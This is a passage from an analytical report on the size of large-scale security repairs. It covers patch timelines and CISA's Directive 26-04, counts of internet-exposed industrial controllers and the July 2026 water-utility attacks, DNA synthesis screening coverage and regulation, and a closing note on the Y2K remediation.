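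Abbasi repeats Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on what any process that depends on human approval can achieve. The evidence for a limit on volume is poor. Organisations closed nine times as many instances within four weeks in 2025 as in 2022, although some of that increase may come from Qualys scanning more machines, an effect Abbasi doesn't separate out. A limit on speed is more plausible, since Sistany notes that 60% to 70% of KEVs are still open after seven days, however mature the organisation's security. But this describes how organisations work now, and Qualys has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells the automated patching that Abbasi recommends.

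How much work would it take to clear the long tail?

- 47 million instances (9% of the total that Qualys measured)
- 15 minutes of staff time for each (assumed)
- 1,800 working hours in a year (assumed)

This comes to about 6,500 person-years, or only 65 if staff could fix 100 instances with each 15-minute action, as they often can when many machines are set up identically. But labour may be the wrong thing to count. CPO Magazine suggests that some fixes are partial because of conflicts with legacy systems, and a hospital that can't update a scanner without breaking its software may need to buy a new scanner.

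### What automatic updates can do

Automatic updates remove most of the delay in installing patches. A browser can check for a new version, download it in the background and switch to it when the user next restarts the browser, even if the user doesn't know there was a flaw.

Routine updates also protect people from flaws that nobody yet knows are important. Abbasi reports that in 2025 organisations patched 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA added those flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. That was 30% more than in the previous year, but the share of all KEV instances patched this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

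The main argument against automatic updates is that a bad one can break many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Vendors can reduce this risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first and waiting to see whether they fail. Waiting a day or two adds little delay compared with the 43-day median.

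Some machines can't restart whenever a vendor chooses. A hospital can't let a device reboot while it is connected to a patient, and IFP gives an average of 491 days for updating hospital equipment, over eleven times Verizon's median. Automatic updates also don't help a router whose manufacturer has stopped writing them. They could therefore speed up patching for most devices without helping many of those that are patched last or never.

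### Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies how quickly they must fix flaws. Under the previous directive, an agency usually had 14 days to fix any KEV, or six months if the flaw was an old one. The new deadlines depend on four questions:

- Is the machine publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
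- Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

The sixteen possible combinations of answers lead to five deadlines, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out.

| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | KEVs that give total control |
| 3 days | Some other dangerous combinations, such as an exposed machine and an automatable attack that gives total control |
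| 14 days | Most other KEVs, and several high-risk combinations outside the catalogue |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable attack that gives partial control of an unexposed machine |
| Next system upgrade | Flaws for which none of the four risk factors applies |

The lowest tier has no fixed deadline. Agencies fix these flaws when the machine next gets "a scheduled major upgrade or rebuild", according to the definition quoted by Inside Government Contracts. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. An agency like that could comply fully while leaving more than half of its known flaws unpatched.

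This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but three days is a demanding target when the median for a full fix elsewhere is 43, and the check for a break-in makes it harder to meet. CISA tells agencies to save the contents of a machine's memory before patching, because turning the machine off erases them, and to finish a report on what they found within 72 hours. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start following the timelines, so there is no record of compliance yet. CISA's guidance also doesn't cover flaws that have no patch.

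The directive partly solves the problem of organisations improving their figures by looking for flaws less often. An agency's deadline starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency's own scan finds it, whichever comes first. That might tempt agencies to scan less, but Sistany points out that they already report their scan results to CISA automatically, so CISA would notice.

He is less happy with the four questions. Three of them (exposure, KEV status and automation) indirectly measure how likely an attacker is to find and use a flaw, and they reflect a time when finding flaws took scarce expertise. A serious design flaw deep inside an unexposed system goes to the bottom of the list, but an attacker who gets into the network some other way could still use it, and AI makes the attacker more likely to find it.

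FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has adopted a stricter rule on automation, under which cloud providers must assume that an attacker can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. Because of the directive, FedRAMP moved the date its new rules become mandatory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Providers that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

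## How many industrial control systems are exposed, and what does securing them take?

In early 2026, about 134,000 hosts on the public internet were running industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical processes such as pumps, valves and breakers. A host is whatever replies at one internet address. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that the number was up roughly 4% from about 129,000 in 2024. About 70% of the hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records usually name the phone or internet company rather than the organisation that runs the equipment.

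Taking one of these systems off the open internet probably requires a few days of work at most, but finding out who owns it can be much harder.

### How a scan recognises a controller

Scanning companies such as Censys and Shodan send short messages to addresses across the internet and record the replies. Many controllers reply in an industrial protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages with other equipment. Rockwell Automation's controllers use one called EtherNet/IP. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) explains that an EtherNet/IP reply gives the manufacturer, model and firmware version without a login. Attackers can therefore use the same scan to find controllers with old firmware.

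The content of the reply matters because the port, the numbered channel on which a device listens, doesn't reliably identify the device. Cheek found 62,060 US addresses that respond on EtherNet/IP's usual port, but Shodan had a product label for only about 1,950. The rest included web servers, home routers and a webcam. Some may be controllers whose replies Shodan doesn't interpret correctly, since Censys finds more Rockwell equipment than Shodan does.

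Scans miss some real controllers too. Two older Rockwell families use a different protocol on a different port. When Cheek searched for them separately, he found 41 in the United States, and 34 of those were missing from the EtherNet/IP results. Outside scans also can't reach devices on a carrier's private network.

### Why the totals disagree

Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared worldwide totals from three scanning services in April 2024. Modbus is the most widespread protocol for industrial sensors and the equipment they control.

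| Service | All industrial devices | Devices using Modbus |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, broad definition | 237,200 | |
| Censys, common industrial protocols only | 106,200 | 54,770 |
| Shodan | 111,100 | 33,036 |
| Shadowserver | 61,700 | about 6,300 |

Kopriva distrusts the highest figure because it includes devices that don't use any common industrial protocol. With those removed, Censys found 44,500 more devices than Shadowserver. Censys found about 48,500 more Modbus devices, which more than accounts for the gap. The Censys and Shodan totals were within 5% of each other, but their Modbus counts differed by more than 21,000, so the close totals are partly a coincidence.

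The total also depends on what is counted. Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) counts services, so a host that answers in two industrial protocols counts twice. This is one reason its figure is higher than the 129,000 hosts for the same year. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, counts every address that the security company Bitsight saw during a month and gets about 180,000 for 2025. A monthly total includes devices that were online for only a few days, and it counts a device twice if its address changed.

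In July, Censys put the number of hosts in early 2026 at 138,000 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). In late August, it removed some hosts that were probably not real industrial devices, which lowered its estimate of growth since 2024 from 7% to 4% (Censys, 2026).

Even 4% is small compared with the unexplained swings in the data. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) tracked exposed systems running Niagara, which manages heating, lighting and security in buildings. Their number rose from 43,167 in June 2025 to over 62,000 in September, then fell to 40,200 by March 2026, and Censys doesn't know why. That temporary rise was nearly four times the total increase in industrial hosts since 2024, so it is safest to assume that exposure has stayed roughly level.

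Much of this "industrial" equipment runs buildings. The March count of Niagara systems is equivalent to 30% of the 134,000 hosts. Building controls can matter a lot, such as when they cool a hospital's servers, but many probably heat ordinary offices. The number of exposed systems whose failure would endanger the public is likely well below 134,000.

### The case of the Rockwell controllers

Counts of exposed Rockwell equipment in the United States during 2026 show how much depends on method.

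| Count | US addresses |
|---|---|
| Censys, 7 April | 3,891 |
| Censys, 30 July | 2,945 |
| Cheek, before removing decoys | 1,610 |
| Cheek, after removing decoys | 1,512 |
| Cheek, everything seen during a month | 2,810 |

Even specialists confuse worldwide counts of exposed devices with US counts. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, gives a range of 1,512 to 4,148 US devices, but 4,148 is Censys's worldwide figure for July.

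Each device should have its own serial number, so Cheek looked for decoys by searching for repeats. He found 42 addresses sharing one serial number, all on rented cloud computers, where nobody would install a real pump controller. Removing decoys lowered his total by only 6% but cut the number of apparent controllers of one model by more than a third.

The monthly count is nearly twice the count at one moment, mostly because devices go offline and return. Little of the difference comes from carriers giving the same devices new addresses. Cheek tracked the devices by model and serial number, and only 28 of 2,623 appeared at more than one address. Umbelino reports that industrial devices in general change address often, but his data covers many manufacturers and countries.

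At least 36% of the addresses counted worldwide were running management software for cellular modems. One modem may have several controllers behind it, so the count is closer to the number of entry points than the number of machines.

The earlier estimate of about 1,900 US installations covers only those reachable at any one time. Cheek's monthly count is 1.86 times his count at one moment, so a repair campaign would have to reach about 3,500 installations. This assumes the devices Censys found go offline as often as those in Cheek's data.

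### The equipment that scans can't see

Exposed systems are a small part of all industrial control equipment, but good estimates of the total are hard to find. Umbelino notes that the number of devices is rarely known even for a single country, so he compares countries by their industrial energy use instead. A rough calculation for one sector gives a sense of scale:

- 52,000 US drinking water systems (measured)
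- 5 controllers per system (assumed)

The result is 260,000 controllers, more than six times the total of about 40,000 exposed industrial hosts of every kind in the United States. Even if drinking water systems averaged one controller each, they alone would have more controllers than the country has exposed industrial hosts.

Many owners of industrial control systems couldn't provide a better count of exposed systems. In a Honeywell survey of 603 security, risk and operations leaders in critical infrastructure, only 21% reported having a complete list of what was connected to their networks, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026).

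This equipment also lasts 20 to 30 years, according to Umbelino. If owners replace it at a steady rate, they will replace 3% to 5% of it a year, or 10% to 15% in three years. Most of today's controllers will still be running then unless someone pays to replace them early.

### Why a patch doesn't fix Modbus

A basic Modbus command specifies a device, an operation, a location in the device's memory and, if the command changes something, a new value. It has no field for a password or signature, so if writing a 1 to a particular location starts a pump, anyone whose message reaches the controller can start it.

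Modbus requires no proof of identity, so even a device that implements it correctly can accept commands from strangers. A patch can fix a programmer's mistakes in implementing Modbus, but this weakness is part of the protocol.

A secure version of Modbus wraps its messages in TLS, the encryption that protects websites. Umbelino says that very few sites use it, and that the same is true of the secure versions of nearly every industrial protocol. Some of these versions need new hardware, and someone has to issue and renew the digital certificates that identify each device. Engineers are also reluctant to change equipment that works.

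Flaws in industrial equipment often have no patch. A study by the security firm Securin found no fix for 42% of the flaws in US water equipment, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. Security Affairs' *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* (2026) reports that network isolation is the only protection against one severe flaw in controllers that water systems use.

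Isolation means putting a gateway between the controller and the internet, so that only approved people can send it messages. This works even for a controller that will never get another update. But the controller still carries out commands from anyone who gets past the gateway, for instance by stealing an employee's password or breaking into another computer on the same network.

### The July 2026 attacks on water systems

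In late July 2026, attackers reached the controllers of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, they disabled computerised controls and briefly shut down the well and treatment plant. In Plymouth, cellular communications failed at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations.

CISA (2026) reported in a 30 July alert that attackers had locked operators out by changing passwords and had disconnected controllers by changing their network addresses. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and some ran equipment by hand for long periods. The FBI and EPA added that at least one organisation had found changes to its controllers' programs at several sites.

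CISA later put the number of targeted water systems at over 100 (Food Manufacturing, *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, 2026). Many of the controllers connected directly to a cellular modem with no firewall or gateway (Paganini, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, 2026). Investigators were looking into possible links to Iran-backed hackers, but the attribution was still uncertain in August.

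The attackers probably reached a sizeable share of the exposed targets. The FBI had seen these attacks only on two families of Rockwell controllers, and Cheek's count of those corresponds to about 650 US installations. If the 100 systems were separate installations with these controllers, the attackers targeted about 15% of the 650 in a month. The share would be lower if many exposed controllers were offline when Cheek counted.

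CISA's advice was simple:

- Disconnect controllers from the internet, and send any remote access through a gateway or virtual private network (VPN).
- Turn on password protection and change default passwords.
- Accept connections only from known computers.
- Keep a clean backup of each controller's program.

CISA addressed this to large, well-run utilities as well as small ones, because a contractor may have installed a modem that the utility never recorded.

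### The work at one site

Neither CISA's alert nor the FBI and EPA's notice gives the hours or money needed to follow its advice. The table divides the work at a small site with a few controllers into steps, and all the hours in it are assumed.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| List controllers and modems, and ask contractors what they installed | 4 |
| Back up the controllers' programs and check them for unauthorised changes | 3 |
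| Travel to the site and install a gateway | 6 |
| Set passwords, restrict connections and lock the controllers' settings | 2 |
| Test remote access and manual operation | 3 |
| Check from outside on several days | 1 |
| **Total** | **19** |

Securing a typical site would take about 19 hours, more than twice the 8 hours assumed in the first estimate for Rockwell equipment. A site that already has a VPN might need only an hour to close the opening, while one with an obsolete modem could need new hardware and several visits. At $100 an hour and $1,000 for equipment (both assumed), securing the typical site would cost about $2,900.

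Many controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to the program when set to "run". The FBI and EPA advise utilities to use this setting, but to check the program first, because the switch could otherwise lock in an attacker's changes. The modem needs securing too, since securing a controller doesn't remove other ways in through the modem.

Small utilities may find even this difficult. The American water industry's association describes utilities as historically under-resourced (AWWA, 2026). Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* cites an EPA finding that over 70% of the water systems inspected since September 2023 were violating basic federal security requirements. Some had never changed their default passwords.

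A utility may also have to wait for the contractor who set up the system. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) advises utilities to keep their own copies of controller programs, so that the contractor doesn't hold the only copies.

Contractors could also reduce the hours needed per site. They often install the same configuration for many customers, which makes a successful attack easier to repeat but also lets the contractor reuse a repair that worked. If a contractor needs 19 hours for the first of twenty identical sites and 8 for each of the others, the average is under 9 hours per site.

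Checking the result requires repeated checks because many devices are sometimes offline. If a controller is reachable on four days out of seven, a single check has a 43% chance of missing it. Three checks on randomly chosen days have only an 8% chance of all missing it.

The best evidence on how long the work takes comes from the water control screens that Censys reported to the EPA in 2024. Utilities had secured about a quarter of the screens within nine days, including the time it took to contact the utilities, so at least some owners can act within days of learning about the problem. But closing off a control screen may be easier than rebuilding the connection to a remote pumping station.

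### Finding the owner

To warn an owner, a researcher normally looks up who registered the internet address. On a mobile network, this usually leads only to the carrier, which has no authority over how the utility configures its equipment. Censys calls this the exposure notification gap. If registration records did not identify the owner of any host on consumer and mobile networks, researchers could not use them to identify the owners of about 94,000 of the 134,000 hosts.

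The apparent location of an IP address doesn't help much in finding the equipment. Cheek found that Verizon's addresses map mostly to a few places where its mobile network joins the internet, which can be far from the equipment. Registration records let him identify a small minority of owners, mainly cities that run their own networks.

Cellular carriers know who pays for each connection, so a few of them could reach a large share of the owners. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Verizon's cellular network has 10% of the world's exposed industrial hosts, or about 13,400, and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens. In April, Verizon and AT&T together had 62% of the world's exposed Rockwell hosts.

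Umbelino wants internet providers to watch for industrial protocols on their networks and alert the customers who use them. This seems to be the most promising way to reach many owners, though the customer on the account may be a contractor who has to be persuaded to pass the warning on. Providers could go further and block industrial traffic from the open internet by default. That would protect owners who ignore warnings, but it would cut off utilities that rely on these connections to run remote equipment. Providers would therefore need to give notice and offer a private connection instead.

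Manufacturers can help too. Umbelino credits Schneider Electric with working with its customers to locate exposed equipment and alerting the people who use it.

Most owners secure their systems when someone can reach them. Utilities eventually secured over 96% of the control screens that Censys had reported to the EPA, according to Censys (2026).

### Where exposure has fallen

Europe's share of exposed industrial hosts fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. The totals imply that the number of exposed hosts in Europe also fell, from about 47,000 to about 43,000. France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of the fall in Europe's share.

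Censys suggests that NIS2, a European Union directive on cybersecurity, may be one factor, but says its data can't establish the cause. If NIS2 were the main cause, exposure would probably have fallen more widely, unless countries applied the directive very differently. But in Umbelino's figures, the number of exposed Modbus addresses fell by 42% in Belgium between the first and second halves of 2025, while it rose by 86% in Portugal and 56% in the Netherlands. He thinks the falls in Belgium are consistent with targeted repairs, but exposure there through BACnet, a protocol for building equipment, rose by 80%.

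Another possibility is that a few mobile carriers changed their networks. In July, Censys found 4,117 exposed controllers of one Siemens model, 86% of them in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria. In each country, most were on the leading mobile carrier's network. If such a carrier moved its customers to private addresses, thousands of controllers could disappear from scans without any work by their owners. That would still improve security, because most attackers couldn't reach them either. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether the hosts disappeared all at once from one network or gradually from many.

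Attacks may also push owners to act, although the effect doesn't always last. From November 2023, attackers compromised at least 75 controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, which had shipped them with the default password "1111". Between June 2025 and March 2026, exposure of these controllers fell by 39% in the United States but by only 2.8% worldwide. In Israel, it fell during the summer of 2025, amid concern about Iranian attacks, then rose from late September and by March 2026 was 12% higher than in June.

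On 17 November, three and a half months after CISA's alert, Securin still found 791 controllers online from one of the two Rockwell families targeted in the July attacks on American water systems. *What Refrigerator Hacks Reveal About ICS Exposure* (Lake, 2026) reports that attackers also hit refrigeration systems in Europe in several waves that autumn.

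## How much DNA synthesis goes unscreened, and what would close the gap?

Nobody has measured what share of DNA orders goes unscreened. The usual estimate of one in five dates from 2009, when five companies announced that they held about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. A newer map lists about 1,000 companies that sell custom DNA. It identifies 69 that screen and 16 that don't, and the practices of the rest are largely unknown.

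Customers order DNA by sending a company the sequence of chemical letters they want. Biologists measure the length of DNA in base pairs, or in bases if it has only one strand. Pieces longer than 200 base pairs count as gene-length, and shorter ones are called oligos. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research and medicine, but a few sequences come from dangerous pathogens. Synthesis screening means checking the sequence against a list of hazards and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. The idea gained attention in 2006, when a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

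### Where "one in five" comes from

In November 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers. The five companies said they had about 80% of global gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009).

The estimate of the consortium's share stayed at about 80% as its membership grew. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) put its 11 members at 80% of the market. A 2018 consortium release carried by SynBioBeta said the consortium had "grown to represent" approximately 80% of capacity, although its five founders had claimed the same share when it launched.

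Other organisations turned this market share into an estimate of unscreened orders. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reasoned that if members have 80% of the market, about one order in five likely goes unscreened. By January 2026, *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) had attributed the 20% estimate to experts. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) traces the 80% figure to 2009 and calls it unverified.

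Even if the 80% were right, it wouldn't show how many orders go unscreened. Suppose consortium members make 80 million bases of DNA in orders that average 4,000 bases, and everyone else makes 20 million in orders that average 1,000. Each group then fills 20,000 orders, so non-members have 20% of production but half of the orders. The unscreened share could also be lower than 20%, because some non-members screen too.

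Member companies don't necessarily screen everything they sell, either. In 2017 they screened double-stranded orders longer than 200 base pairs, and DiEuliis and colleagues thought screening oligos would be prohibitively expensive.

A small unscreened share of the market could account for most of the risk. Almost all unscreened orders are harmless, but the few customers who mean harm have a reason to prefer a supplier that doesn't screen.

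### Newer counts of suppliers

The map comes from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Two 2026 publications give different totals for it.

| What is counted | Companies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Companies on the IBBIS map | 1,000, in 81 countries | RAND |
| Companies on the IBBIS map | More than 700 | Zakaria and colleagues |
| Makers of gene-length DNA | About 200 | IFP |
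| Makers of short oligos | Up to five times as many | IFP |
| Makers of custom DNA or RNA in the EU | About 150 | RAND |

The second row is from *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), and the next two are from *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (IFP, 2026). Part of the confusion is about what counts as a supplier. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) describes the 700 as companies that sell, resell or distribute custom DNA, so some of them don't make any.

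Both publications give 69 as the number of companies known to screen, so the share is at least 7% if there are 1,000 companies, or almost 10% if there are 700. On RAND's figures, the share would be 98% if every company with unknown practices screened. A range of 7% to 98% is too wide to be much use, but contacting a random sample of 100 of the companies with unknown practices would narrow it a great deal.

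Researchers in 15 African countries reported in interviews with IBBIS that the companies they bought from did little or no screening.

Large companies are more likely to screen than small ones, so the screened share of sales is much higher than 7%. RAND cites an estimate that five companies (GenScript, Thermo Fisher, Twist Bioscience, IDT and Eurofins) earn 45–50% of global gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to the consortium. The other members would need to earn another 30–35% for the consortium to reach 80%. That is possible, but nobody has published figures that show it.

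Suppliers also seem to be distributed differently from sales. IFP puts 33% of gene-length suppliers in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Hovde and colleagues put the United States' share of the world market at 55% by value. A US law would therefore cover more than half of sales, but only a quarter of suppliers if it applied only to companies based there.

### Machines that make DNA on site

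Laboratories can also make DNA themselves, and orders to suppliers don't show how much. Benchtop chemical synthesizers have been on sale since the 1980s. According to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), these older machines make single strands of fewer than 50 bases, while some current models are limited to about 80 and their manufacturers have no plans to extend that limit much. IFP doesn't say how many of either are in use, so the estimate lacks that number.

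Companies are developing benchtop synthesizers that can make longer DNA. In December 2024, the most capable one on IFP's list was DNA Script's SYNTAX, which cost $292,000 and made strands of up to 120 bases. Two other companies, Evonetix and Switchback Systems, claimed that their planned machines would make gene-length DNA, but neither had a price or a release date.

IFP worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to predict what would come next. The sales forecasts appear to refer to 2030.

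| Forecast made in December 2024 | Median | 25th–75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First machine to make 5,000 base pairs | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| First machine to make 10,000 base pairs | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Machines sold worldwide that can make 1,000 base pairs | 92 | 17 to 297 |
| Machines sold worldwide that can make 5,000 base pairs | 54 | 11 to 172 |
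| Cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |

There is little evidence yet on whether these forecasts are accurate. After August 2025, the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* still gave 120 base pairs as the limit. It draws on IFP's report for another point, so it may not be an independent check. In June 2026, IFP said that few machines were installed and that they were on track to make longer sequences, but it didn't name a new model.

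Price is a good reason to expect low sales. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a $190,000 machine costs as much as roughly 900 to 2,700 orders, not counting chemicals. Laboratories might still want one for speed or privacy.

If sales are near the median, securing these machines means working with a handful of manufacturers and perhaps a hundred buyers, which is easiest before the machines ship. IFP says nobody works on this full-time.

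### What universal screening would require

Software for checking sequences is already available. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, SecureDNA's free tool flags matches as short as 30 base pairs, and SeqScreen-Nano, also free, flags matches as short as 50. IBBIS has a free tool too, and companies such as Battelle and Aclid sell commercial ones. Screening short orders now looks less expensive than it did in 2017.

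Suppliers still need an agreed list of what to look for. Each member of the consortium keeps its own database, and IFP says no government has issued a sufficiently detailed standard. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists that Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much was enough. A voluntary group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has categorised over 1.1 million sequences to try to settle this.

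Checking customers takes more labour, because someone has to confirm that a person works where they claim to and has a plausible use for the DNA. IFP cites a study in which each check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at equal or better accuracy. For a new customer who places one typical order, AI assistance would cut the cost of the check from 7–20% of the order's price to about 1–2%. A credential that suppliers share would save more, since a researcher who buys from three suppliers now has to pass three checks.

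Benchtop DNA synthesizers need built-in screening so that they make a sequence only after it passes. An offline machine can still work this way if someone carries the permission to it on a hardware token. SecureDNA has implemented this.

Finally, someone has to test whether the screening works. The US government's 2024 framework for federally funded purchases let suppliers attest to their own screening, and independent tests later showed that some suppliers that claimed to screen did so poorly. Counting the companies that say they screen therefore overstates coverage.

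Here is a rough estimate of the labour needed to set up screening everywhere and audit it:

- 931 companies not known to screen (RAND's 1,000 minus 69)
- 400 hours for each to set up screening (assumed)
- 80 hours a year to audit each of the 1,000 companies (assumed)
- 1,800 working hours in a year (assumed)

Setting up screening would take about 210 person-years, and auditing it would take about 44 person-years annually. The first figure is probably too high, since some of the 931 already screen and others only resell. Neither figure includes the ongoing review of customers and flagged orders. Even if the work took five times as long, labour would not be the main obstacle. But IFP estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, so most of the auditors would have to be newly recruited.

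### Would 80% be enough?

IFP proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It doesn't think every supplier has to screen. In its model, moving from 10% to 20% coverage achieves almost nothing, while the benefits rise quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP admits that 80% is not itself a threshold.

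If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.9). IFP's case therefore depends heavily on deterrence. A customer who can't tell which suppliers screen risks a police investigation by ordering from any of them. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it.

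The comparison works only if suppliers report suspicious orders and someone investigates. Suppliers told RAND they knew of no established way to report such orders outside the consortium. They had contacts in the United States and Britain but none for the EU, and didn't know what happened after a report. For now, a refused order may have no further consequences.

Deterring attackers by keeping them unsure which suppliers screen also makes screening harder to measure. IFP opposes publishing lists of companies that screen, because the lists would reveal which ones don't. The count of 69 depends on companies whose screening is publicly identifiable, so if suppliers followed IFP's advice, the public figures would get worse as security improved. Regulators could avoid this by auditing suppliers confidentially and publishing only national totals.

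Even with perfect compliance, screening laws in the three largest markets would not quite reach the 80% target. Of 200 gene-length suppliers, 160 would have to screen, and the United States, China and the EU have about 138. The other 22 or so would have to come from the roughly 62 suppliers elsewhere. Including makers of short oligos would make the target much harder to reach.

### Costs and benefits

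The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated in December 2025 that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 of benefits for every £1 spent. IFP reports the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years. If both figures use the same basis, screening would cost about £60 million a year and bring about £210 million a year in benefits.

RAND's study for the EU compares three policies:

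| Policy | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening | €4.6 billion |

RAND estimates that the mandatory policy would bring €6 of benefits per €1 of cost, which implies costs of about €900 million a year. That is about the size of the whole EU market for synthetic DNA and RNA, which RAND puts at $800 million to $1,085 million. The costs can be this high because they include the value of research that screening delays, prevents or drives abroad. RAND also assumes that each customer check on a flagged order costs €100, although some companies report paying about $20.

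These estimates aren't independent. RAND adapted the British model, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, commissioned RAND's study. Sentinel Bio staff also wrote IFP's 2026 essay.

A bigger problem is that most of the benefit comes from preventing events so rare that nobody can measure their frequency. IFP says there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. It is easier to calculate how much prevention would justify the cost. Assuming a severe pandemic would cost the UK £500 billion, spending £60 million a year would break even if it lowered the annual chance of one by 0.012 percentage points, or about 1 in 8,000. Whether screening in one country can achieve that is a matter of judgement, but the required reduction is small.

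### The law in 2026

No binding global standard requires suppliers to screen, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes. Several governments are working on national rules.

The American framework of 2024 required recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. It also led one German supplier to adopt a better screening tool, because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. Suppliers were due to start checking every stretch of 50 bases on 13 October 2026, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). But in May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline, and the replacement had not appeared by June 2026. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health said it would follow the 2024 version, while other organisations put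 it on hold.

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741) early that year. It would require everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers to people in the United States, including foreign companies, to screen sequences and customers, with audits and unannounced tests. It would also set up a way to compare suspicious orders across suppliers. Companies that break the rules could owe up to $750,000, and individuals up to $500,000.

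Congress was still considering such legislation in June, according to Zakaria and colleagues. The bill gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to write the rules. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by the start of 2028, and suppliers might get further time after that to comply.

| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| EU | The Commission proposed mandatory screening in the Biotech Act in December 2025, including for benchtop machines. Negotiations were continuing in March 2026. |
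| UK | Guidance since October 2024, with voluntary compliance. The government has named mandatory screening a priority. |
| New Zealand | A gene technology bill with screening duties and penalties was at its second reading in March 2026. |
| India | No dedicated rules, although it has the third-largest number of suppliers. |

China matters most among the remaining countries because it has a third of the gene-length suppliers. Some leading Chinese companies belong to the consortium, but as of January only one had declared that it followed the US framework.

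Export controls apply to benchtop DNA synthesizers that can make strands longer than 1,500 base pairs. They don't apply to domestic sales, or to a machine that can only make strands of up to 1,000 base pairs.

### What a small number of firms changes

Governments can reach most of the gene synthesis market through a few hundred companies. When a company starts screening, the change covers all its customers at once, and unlike users of patched software, they have nothing to install. Companies also don't need to go back through old orders, because they can screen new ones without doing so. But they have to keep screening every new order and updating their lists for as long as they sell DNA.

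This advantage is smaller for short oligos because far more companies make them, and it would shrink further if benchtop synthesizers became cheap enough for many laboratories to stop ordering DNA.

Screening every commercial order would still leave gaps. RAND's proposal excludes strands of 50 base pairs or fewer, and RAND rules out screening those under 31 because so many laboratories use them for routine tests. A law that covers only new sales would not add screening to machines already in laboratories. A researcher with good credentials could pass every check and later misuse the DNA, and a list of known hazards can miss a new one. Some of the danger doesn't involve synthesis, and IFP considers securing collections of live pathogens about as important as securing the DNA supply.

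## How long did earlier worldwide repairs take?

The United States spent about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001 repairing the Year 2000 flaw, known as Y2K, more than half of it in 1998 and 1999. No other programme has come so close to repairing a whole civilization's software, so the Y2K repair is a useful check on estimates built from assumed hours and prices. Two unfinished migrations, to quantum-resistant encryption and to a new kind of internet address, have moved more slowly.

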